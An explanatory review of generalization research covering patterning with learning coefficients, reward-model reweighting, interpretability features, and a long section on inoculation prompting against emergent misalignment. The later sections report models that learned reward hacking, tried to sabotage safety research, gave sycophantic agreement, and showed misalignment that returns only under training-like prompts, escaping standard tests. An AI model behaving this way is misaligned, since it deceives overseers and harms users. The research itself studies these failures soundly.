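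A simpler explanation also fits both directions. An almost nested sequence breaks the nesting rule only at its last two symbols, so it gives little evidence to a network that checks for violations. An almost equal sequence usually breaks the rule for much longer, which makes violations easier to detect. Perhaps networks learn to rely on whichever signal works better on the examples they are trained on most. This explanation is easier to think of after seeing the results, but it doesn't involve learning coefficients. Wang and Murfet did not compare their selection with a simpler one, such as emphasizing the sequences on which one kind of network had the highest loss.

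### The size of the effect

Wang and Murfet predicted which way accuracy would move but not how far. They explained afterwards that the almost nested sequences had the larger effect because they were rarer in the original data. About 0.5% of random sequences are almost nested, compared with 3.7% that are almost equal.

The Bayesian formula does imply effect sizes, but they are hard to reconcile with the experiment. With 200,000 examples, a gap of 1 in the learning coefficient should give odds of about 200,000 to one, but training on the original data produced a mixture of both rules. Either the two coefficients were almost equal or gradient descent follows the Bayesian odds only loosely. The mismatch isn't a refutation, because the formula is approximate.

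The losses also have to be almost exactly equal. The formula multiplies the average loss by 200,000, so a difference of 0.00006 would matter as much as a gap of 1 in the coefficient. Networks that answer every training question correctly can still differ in loss by more than that, because they can differ in confidence.

### A larger test on reward models

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a language model's answers and learns from pairs in which one answer was preferred to the other. Such models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench tests for this bias in three parts. The better answer is the longer or more formatted one in the Easy part and the plainer one in the Hard part, while in the Normal part the styles match.

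The researchers measured how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on the three parts. They calculated a weight for every pair to try to raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses, then retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Over five seeds, accuracy on the Hard part rose by 14.2 percentage points and accuracy on the Easy part fell by 14.0. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4 points.

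This time they did test a simpler reweighting, based only on the difference in length between the two answers. The table gives accuracies from a single run of each.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only model overcorrected so much that it did better on Hard than on Easy. But the researchers had made its weights extremely sensitive to length. When the preferred answer's length advantage was one standard deviation above average, the pair got a weight of about −1.5, which reverses the preference and strengthens it. They concede that a gentler version might give a better balance, so the comparison rules out only this crude way of penalizing length.

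The theory again gave the direction of the change but not its size. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes were far too large to guarantee that the linear approximation held, and they chose the strength by trying several. Some results also don't match the targets. They aimed for a lower Normal loss, but Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. In a second experiment, they set separate targets by subject and aimed for twice as large a change in code as in mathematics, but Hard accuracy rose by 2.1 points in code and 22.7 in mathematics. Accuracy and loss can move differently, so these are only rough checks.

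The weights did help explain a side effect. The reweighted model's Easy accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal had fallen by 44.1 points. Patterning had given very low weights to 2,112 pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on the Hard part remained. This is good evidence that those weights caused most of the damage.

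These results don't test the learning coefficient, because the researchers tried to change losses on a benchmark. Their susceptibilities are a Bayesian form of influence functions, an older way of estimating how each training example affects a model. The results therefore support the idea that estimated influences can guide reweighting, which someone could accept without believing anything else in singular learning theory.

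The weights also transferred to other models without new measurements. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a model from another family. The gains within the family suggest that the weights capture something about the data, not just the geometry around one trained network.

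### Features that predict without causing

Li and colleagues had instead asked whether researchers can tell which rule a network has learned for the parentheses task by looking inside it, using only in-distribution data. They trained 270 networks with different depths, widths, weight decay and random seeds. All reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, but their out-of-distribution accuracy varied widely.

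Some attention heads tracked nesting depth, the number of parentheses still open at each point. Networks with such heads were more likely to follow Nested. To test whether these heads caused that behavior, the researchers replaced all attention in each network with uniform attention, which gives every earlier symbol equal weight.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads attended to positions where the depth was negative, meaning that more parentheses had closed than opened. When the researchers removed these heads' attention patterns, the networks became less accurate out of distribution, as one would expect if the heads helped to implement Nested. Other heads attended to positions whose depth had the same sign as the final depth. These heads predicted Nested just as well, but removing their attention patterns made the networks more accurate.

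Removing attention patterns lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.5% on average, and the effects on in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were weakly correlated, at 0.24. A researcher who tested a mechanism only on in-distribution data could therefore wrongly conclude that it didn't matter for out-of-distribution data.

Li and colleagues use this to argue for instrumentalism, the view that science aims at successful prediction and not at the truth about hidden mechanisms, citing Duhem as a source. They hold that an interpretation of a network is good if it predicts what the network will do on new inputs, even if the features it mentions are only traces left by the real algorithm.

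Their networks also raise a problem for the idea that training favours the simpler rule. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards Nested but one- and three-layer networks towards Equal-Count, so neither rule is simpler for every architecture. The learning coefficient could be consistent with this, since it depends on the architecture. Checking whether the difference between the two rules' learning coefficients changes sign between two and three layers would be a useful test.

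### Markers of failure

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to image classifiers and compares it to medicine, where doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone had worked out the biology.

Their markers describe the cloud of points that a network's internal features form for each class of image. One is the cloud's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent differences among its images that matter for classification. Another, called utility, falls when the network squeezes a class together more than necessary. The researchers trained networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then kept the features fixed and fitted a new last layer to classes the networks had never seen. Networks with similar accuracy on the original classes varied widely in accuracy on the new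 ones, and those with low dimension and utility tended to do worse.

They then tried the markers on 20 publicly available architectures, each with an older set of weights and a newer set that had higher ImageNet accuracy. When both markers predicted that the same set would transfer better, the prediction was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was correct only 37% of the time.

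The gap is less impressive than it looks because the markers favoured the older weights for all but one of the architectures in those 126 comparisons. Based on the accuracies Chou and colleagues report, always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of them, or 67%. The markers were therefore right about six percentage points more often than a rule that requires no measurement, though nobody would have known in advance to use that rule.

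The markers also did not carry over to another kind of shift, corrupted versions of familiar images, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Networks with random weights have a very high effective dimension but generalize badly, so the relation holds only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well.

### The realist reply

A realist, who thinks science should describe the mechanisms that really exist, can accept all these correlations and still ask when they will stop holding. A trace predicts behaviour only while it stays connected to whatever produces the behaviour. Li and colleagues found that a quarter of the heads that matched the sign of the final depth on familiar data switched to detecting negative depth on the out-of-distribution test. Without some idea of the mechanism, it is hard to know which correlations will hold when the data shift again.

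Someone who wants to change a network also needs to know which features cause its behavior, not just which ones predict it. Heads that match the sign of the final depth predict the Nested rule, so a designer might encourage them because of that correlation, but the experiments suggest that this could lower out-of-distribution accuracy. By Woodward's standard, a feature is a cause only if intervening on it changes the outcome. Chou and colleagues suggest training networks to have better geometry but leave that experiment to future work, so nobody knows yet whether their markers cause the outcome or only predict it.

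The realist can also question how much the failed interventions show. Li and colleagues removed every attention pattern at once, which they acknowledge makes it hard to say what any particular head does. A more precise intervention, tested on the shifted data, might have found a mechanism that explains both types of head. Li and colleagues also needed an intervention to discover that one type interferes with nesting, since the correlations could not distinguish the two types.

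Instrumentalists can fairly point to the almost equal data, where Wang and Murfet steered networks in the intended direction even though they were wrong about how the complexities would change. Hacking regarded control as the best reason to believe in an unobservable entity, but control evidently doesn't require a correct account of every step. The mistake would matter, though, if Wang and Murfet wanted to know how much more almost equal data they could add before the effect reversed.

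## Inoculation prompting and emergent misalignment

Wang and Murfet steered networks by changing which examples the networks learned from. Inoculation prompting changes only the prompts in the training data and keeps the answers the same. Researchers use it to stop a language model from learning a bad habit along with a useful skill. They usually test it on questions unlike the training data, and it often does very well. Researchers have several theories of why, and some imply that the tests didn't measure what they seemed to.

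### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained existing models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples paired programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user about the flaws. When asked questions that had nothing to do with code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers and users, and Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from one narrow task to unrelated situations.

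The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would wish for. Another language model grades the answers, and researchers report the share that are misaligned.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed aligned, as did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gave a non-malicious reason for the code, so the examples no longer taught malice.

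### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. Researchers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts but leave the answers unchanged, fine-tune the model on this data, and omit the request when they test the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a toy case. They rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. The model learned to answer in Spanish and in capitals, even on unrelated questions. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" as the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Tested without that instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. After training with an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish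 and almost never used capitals.

In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

To prevent emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training datasets. One contained insecure code, and another answers that exploited a scoring rule. The third contained only unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on these also causes some emergent misalignment. The prompt almost eliminated the misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code, so the prompt hadn't stopped them from learning altogether.

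Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other tasks in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They measured how often each candidate prompt produced the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning, and correlated this with how well the prompt protected the model.

| Training task | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python problems | Code that passes the visible test but is wrong | 0.57 |
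| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambience | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Persuasive replies on Reddit | Toxic language | 0.69 |

The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four, mostly with little loss of the useful skill. In one version of the Python task, every training solution cheated by hard-coding the expected output. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still wrote more correct programs than before training, probably because it had learned syntax and how to follow instructions. But small changes in a prompt's wording could make a large difference. For the divisor task, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

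### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main accounts of why this works:

- Reduced pressure. The prompt already produces the behaviour, so training has little reason to change the model. If so, prompts that produce the behaviour more strongly should protect better, and so should anything else that produces it during training.
- A truthful account. The prompt tells the model that the behaviour is expected in this situation and compatible with being a good assistant, so the model doesn't learn that it is a bad one. If so, the same information should help when it reaches the model by another route, and an intervention that conveys no information shouldn't help.
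- Attribution. Training strengthens the link between the instruction and the behaviour, and not a general tendency. The instruction must be relevant, but the model needn't believe anything about its situation. The behaviour should return with the instruction.
- Conditionalization. Training ties whatever the model learns to any fixed feature of the training prompts. An unrelated prompt should then work too, and it should suppress the useful skill along with the bad habit.

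Reduced pressure means that the model needs to change less to fit the training data. If the behaviour is treated as a single choice to which the model gives probability p, the training loss is −log p, and each step raises the behaviour's score in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.01 with an ordinary prompt and 0.9 with the inoculation prompt, the inoculation prompt lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.11 and 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.1, so each step raises the score about a tenth as much.

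Wichers and colleagues favour this explanation. Tan and colleagues offer a similar one, in which the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising. The truthful account comes mainly from work on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic recommended that developers give models an accurate understanding of their situation during training.

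All four accounts predict that a model will behave better when researchers remove the prompt, so the original improvement couldn't be evidence for one over the others.

### Prompts with no relevant meaning

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) tried to measure how much of the effect comes from conditionalization. They rebuilt seven experiments from the two original papers, training with the usual inoculation prompts, with irrelevant ones such as a fact about honey or Venus, and with thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt. If the model ties its behaviour to a fixed string of words, training with an irrelevant string should also suppress that behaviour, and varying the words should weaken the effect.

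In the table, the wanted trait is the one the researchers want to keep. In the three experiments on emergent misalignment, the wanted trait is the narrow habit, such as giving bad medical advice, which stands in for a useful skill.

| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait | Fixed inoculation prompt suppresses both traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
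| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Insecure code | Moderate evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Exploiting scoring rules | Moderate evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
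| Python problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Replies on Reddit | Moderate evidence | Inconclusive | Moderate evidence |

Inoculation prompting can also suppress wanted traits, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the view that it targets only the unwanted one. When Riché and Warncke trained a model to answer in French and in capitals, a fixed prompt about capitals suppressed the French almost entirely as well. Rephrasing the prompt restored the French while the capitals stayed suppressed. They saw such a clean separation in only a few cases. More often, rephrasing also restored much of the unwanted trait, and in models trained on insecure code it completely removed the protection against misalignment.

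Rephrasing isn't a clean test, though, as Riché and Warncke acknowledge. It removes the fixed pattern, but it may also make the model slower to learn the connection between the request and the behaviour, which would weaken the protection even if conditionalization played no part.

They also found that the wording of harmless prompts affects how much misalignment appears in tests. Models trained with Qwen's default system prompt showed less misalignment when tested with "You are a helpful assistant" than models both trained and tested with that prompt. Changing the prompt between training and testing was enough to hide part of what the first group had learned, even though nobody had tried to inoculate them.

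Another problem is that some prompts describe exactly what the dataset teaches. If the model is prompted to give harmful medical advice and every training answer is harmful medical advice, it has almost nothing left to learn. Its good behaviour afterwards may only show that the fine-tuning changed it very little.

These experiments have several weaknesses. Riché and Warncke trained only one model for each condition, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Their models were weaker than the strongest ones in the original studies, and they used a different test of emergent misalignment. Many of their pairs of traits were related, so a change in one could directly cause a change in the other. For example, when they added citing sources as another wanted trait, inoculation increased it, perhaps because misaligned models cite fewer sources. The experiment with Reddit replies started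 from a model that was already much more persuasive than the one in the original study, so training made it less persuasive instead of more.

Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation prompting works well, most of its effect is on the unwanted trait, and some is general conditionalization. They couldn't say how large the conditionalization effect is, and it seems to vary a lot between experiments. They don't claim that the earlier results were wrong.

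### Prompts that differ only in meaning

The original papers had already included placebo prompts, and theirs mostly failed. Tan and colleagues compared two long prompts for training on insecure code that differed only in the middle. One included a statement that the model's code often contains a subtle error, and the other a statement that users often ask for code. Only the one about errors prevented misalignment. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that irrelevant instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse than relevant ones. If conditionalization were the whole explanation, the irrelevant prompts should have worked too.

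Tan and colleagues ran a neater test by giving arbitrary prompts a meaning. They first taught a model to speak Spanish when the prompt says "You are Bob" and to use capitals when it says "You are Alice". Then they fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish with one of these prompts. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it. "You are Alice" also suppressed capitals, but less well than an explicit instruction to use them. The two prompts are nearly identical as strings, so conditionalization alone doesn't explain why they would suppress different traits.

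*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of them trained on data chosen to encourage good behaviour. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in all three. That drop alone can't rule out conditionalization, in which the model merely learns to misbehave whenever it sees the prompt, because the comparison models were trained without such a prompt. But inoculation prompts also reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. Conditionalization alone can't easily explain that remaining protection.

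MacDiarmid and colleagues provided similar evidence from reinforcement learning. They trained models on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The models learned to cheat, then also tried to sabotage safety research and cooperated with malicious users. The researchers compared five additions to the system prompt. Presenting the cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%, although the models still cheated. Presenting the cheating as more misaligned made the wider misalignment worse, as Jose (2026) notes in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?*.

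If a fixed prompt worked only by absorbing the behaviour, it should have helped regardless of what it said about cheating. The result therefore shows that the prompt's meaning matters, but it doesn't show that the model needs a truthful account of its situation. A prompt that condemns cheating also makes cheating less likely at first, so training has to apply more pressure to produce it. The theory of reduced pressure therefore predicts the same pattern.

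### Inoculation without words

Researchers can also supply the unwanted trait without a prompt. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inoculation Adapters* with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model. They trained one adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They froze it, attached it to the model, and trained a second adapter on data with both the wanted and unwanted traits. They then discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

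In their most striking example, they fine-tuned a model on French answers written only in a cipher. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places in the alphabet, the next by 8, and so on, so "la" becomes "si". They wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to write in the cipher. An ordinary inoculation prompt failed because the model couldn't write in the cipher when asked to. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although this training included no French in plain text.

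Across nine experiments and five model families, the simplest version of the method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompts did, but preserved less of the wanted ones. Two more elaborate versions preserved more and suppressed less. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain.

The controls matter more for testing the theories. A random adapter of the same size gave almost the same result as ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait somewhat, but much less than the right adapter did. We would expect these results if conditionalization contributes a little to the suppression and the adapter's content accounts for most of it.

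These results count against the truthful account. An adapter that produces malicious answers doesn't tell the model that such answers are acceptable during training, yet it protects the model. The training loss also started lower with the adapter attached, as the theory of reduced pressure requires. A truthful account might still help when researchers use prompts, since prompts and adapters could protect the model in different ways. But Tan and colleagues' most successful prompt wasn't truthful or reassuring either. It described the model as evil, even when the training answers only expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature.

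### Teaching the belief in advance

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the truthful account more directly. If the prompt works because the model believes that cheating is acceptable in training, teaching it that belief beforehand should work too. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests it could pass by cheating.

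The documents seemed to work at first, as the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. Models trained with an ordinary inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

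Here the researchers produced the belief proposed as the mediator but didn't get the effect. A defender of the truthful account can reply that the model didn't really hold the belief. Jose and Stastny partly agree. They suggest that the documents changed the model's statements about cheating but didn't break its association between cheating and bad character, which it had learned from far more text. They also showed that documents can change how a model generalizes when there is no old association to overcome. After reading documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat also judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions.

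The reply may be right, but if a belief counts as real only when it prevents misalignment, no experiment of this kind could refute the theory. Another possible explanation is that the documents had a harmful side effect that hid a benefit, since they made the model somewhat more misaligned before it learned to cheat. The study also used only one model and one set of tasks, and larger collections of documents might do better.

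### What the improvement measured

Most tests of inoculation prompting remove the prompt and ask ordinary questions. A model that behaves well on these tests may have learned to show the bad behaviour only under conditions the tests didn't include, so good results don't prove that it never learned the behaviour in a general form.

In the first study, Tan and colleagues noticed that some system prompts brought the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues examined this effect in detail and called it conditional misalignment. Inoculated models could look well aligned on the standard questions but misbehave when the test prompts resembled the training prompts. The resemblance could be superficial, and some of the prompts that brought back the behaviour were harmless or even had the opposite meaning. Diluting the bad data with good data and training further on good data left the same weakness.

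The problem affects one of the control experiments that had suggested the truthful account. GPT-4.1 seemed to stay aligned after training on insecure code that had been requested for educational purposes. But when Dubiński and colleagues phrased the test questions like those requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o, an earlier model, barely showed the effect. Giving a good reason for the requests had therefore reduced the misalignment in GPT-4.1 but also hidden some of what remained.

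In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a model an invented word to mark unsafe training examples. Prompts that used the word raised the model's misalignment score on unfamiliar questions from 0.17 to between 0.27 and 0.37. Negated versions of these prompts often still brought out bad behaviour, so the model seemed to respond more to the word than to the prompt's meaning.

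Similar internal states predict the return of misalignment better than similar wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, recorded a model's internal state just before it began to answer. The closer a test prompt brought this state to the average state during inoculated training, the more misalignment returned. The correlation was 0.89 in a smaller Qwen model and 0.77 in a larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for the similarity of the prompts' text. This suggests that the internal state may mediate the effect, but Kwon and colleagues didn't change the state to see whether the behaviour changed too.

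These findings change what we can conclude from the original improvement. Suppose a model that learned no general misalignment would pass the standard test with probability 0.95, and one that is misaligned only under certain conditions would pass with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, so passing hardly helps to tell them apart. Passing is still strong evidence that the model isn't unconditionally misaligned, which benefits anyone who uses it with ordinary prompts.

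Tests of inoculation prompting also differ from the other out-of-distribution tests because the prompt itself adds a shift, since it is present in training and absent from the test. Geirhos and colleagues could compare different training methods on the same shift when they tested networks on corrupted photographs, but an inoculated model is tested further from its training conditions than the ordinary model it is compared with. Riché and Warncke recommend training the ordinary model with a different prompt that is also absent from the test, so that both models face a comparable shift.

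Researchers have begun to design methods to address this problem. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the inoculation prompt for the mixed data and pairs a set of clean examples with prompts that don't request the bad behaviour, to preserve wanted traits and narrow the range of prompts that bring the unwanted ones back. In the adapter experiments, the researchers found no new triggers left by the simplest adapters, using either their own prompts or an automated search. This makes sense if the bad behaviour depends on the adapter, because a prompt can't restore an adapter that has been discarded.

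A low score can also be misleading if the model has replaced one bad answer with another. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a stricter version of the divisor task to study models that agree with a user's wrong answer. The researchers tried 16 prompts in each of two positions, with four random seeds. Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by up to 55.3 points for one prompt. But the models actually corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time in every condition. They refused the task, gave no clear answer, or claimed to disagree while repeating the user's mistake.

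This failure doesn't refute any of the four explanations, because none of them implies that suppressing agreement will teach a model to correct people. But it shows that testing only for agreement can exaggerate the benefit. The study also found that how strongly a prompt produced the behaviour before training only weakly predicted the prompt's effect, which is mild evidence against a simple form of the reduced-pressure explanation.

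### Which explanations survive

Conditionalization clearly happens, but it is very unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the results with placebo prompts, "You are Bob" and random adapters. The truthful account looks weak for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, because adapters work without describing the situation and a prompt that describes the model as evil also works.

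Reduced pressure and attribution both remain possible explanations, and they are hard to separate. Wichers and colleagues found one result that favours attribution. A Qwen model that had never learned to follow instructions didn't cheat on the Python problems when prompted to, but some of the same prompts still protected it during training. Because the prompts didn't make cheating more likely, they couldn't have reduced the pressure at the start. The model may instead have quickly learned to connect the request with cheating, which then reduced the pressure to cheat in general. Riché and Warncke suggest a mechanism of this kind, which would make the two explanations parts of one process.

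Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name. Inoculated models rarely did so under ordinary conditions, but did so nearly 100% of the time when the researchers restored the training prompt. That prompt only told the model to adopt an unexpected character, so its link to Hitler must have come from training. Attribution predicts this result better than reduced pressure alone, which doesn't explain why the prompt came to have such a strong effect.

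Evidence from adapters, however, slightly favours the explanation that inoculation reduces the pressure to learn the unwanted behaviour. Training can't strengthen a frozen adapter, so the protection probably comes from the behaviour the adapter already supplies. But the second adapter, which is being trained, could still learn to rely on the frozen one, and whatever it learned this way would stop working once the frozen one was removed. A test would be to measure how much the unwanted behaviour grows during training while the inoculation adapter is attached. If reduced pressure is the explanation, the behaviour should grow least where the protection is strongest.

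### Why reinforcement learning may differ

Most of the evidence against the truthful account comes from supervised fine-tuning, while its strongest support comes from reinforcement learning. This could matter because in supervised fine-tuning the answers are the same whatever the prompt says. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so the prompt also affects what it tries and how it reasons. A model told that cheating is allowed may cheat openly, while one told that cheating is forbidden may reason about how to deceive someone. Training then reinforces the deceptive reasoning along with the cheating.

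Dubiński and colleagues tested two of these differences separately, without using reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers that it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was restored, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning, and to 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on having the reasoning in the training data. In a further test, learning from its own answers didn't help a Qwen model.

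The pressure on the model also works differently. Jose and Stastny used a common method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If every attempt cheats successfully, none earns an above-average reward, and the model stops learning from that problem. A prompt that makes the model cheat from the start could therefore reduce how much training it receives. This would be a form of reduced pressure that doesn't require the model to understand why cheating is acceptable.

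MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewriting the prompts afterwards and using supervised fine-tuning on the resulting transcripts did not prevent misalignment, especially in tasks where the model acts on its own. In supervised fine-tuning, Jose couldn't reproduce the harm from presenting bad behaviour as even worse. The two settings therefore seem to give different results, and evidence from one may not apply to the other.

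The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiment with openly available models in 2026. The prompt that asked the model to cheat produced the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result. Misalignment was rare on most of their tests and the error bars were wide, so they agreed that this comparison is weak evidence. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* notes that their models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. If cheating doesn't reliably cause wider misalignment, it is hard to tell whether a prompt prevents it. Jose and Stastny reproduced both the misalignment and the benefit of the prompt, but with a different model and different tasks.

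An inoculation adapter could help to show whether the explanation in Anthropic's prompts matters. Researchers could train an adapter to cheat on programming tasks and attach it during reinforcement learning, with no prompt about whether cheating is acceptable. If the adapter protected the model as well as the prompts did, a truthful explanation would be unnecessary there too. If the adapter failed while the prompts worked, and the model cheated equally often in both cases, the explanation would probably matter.
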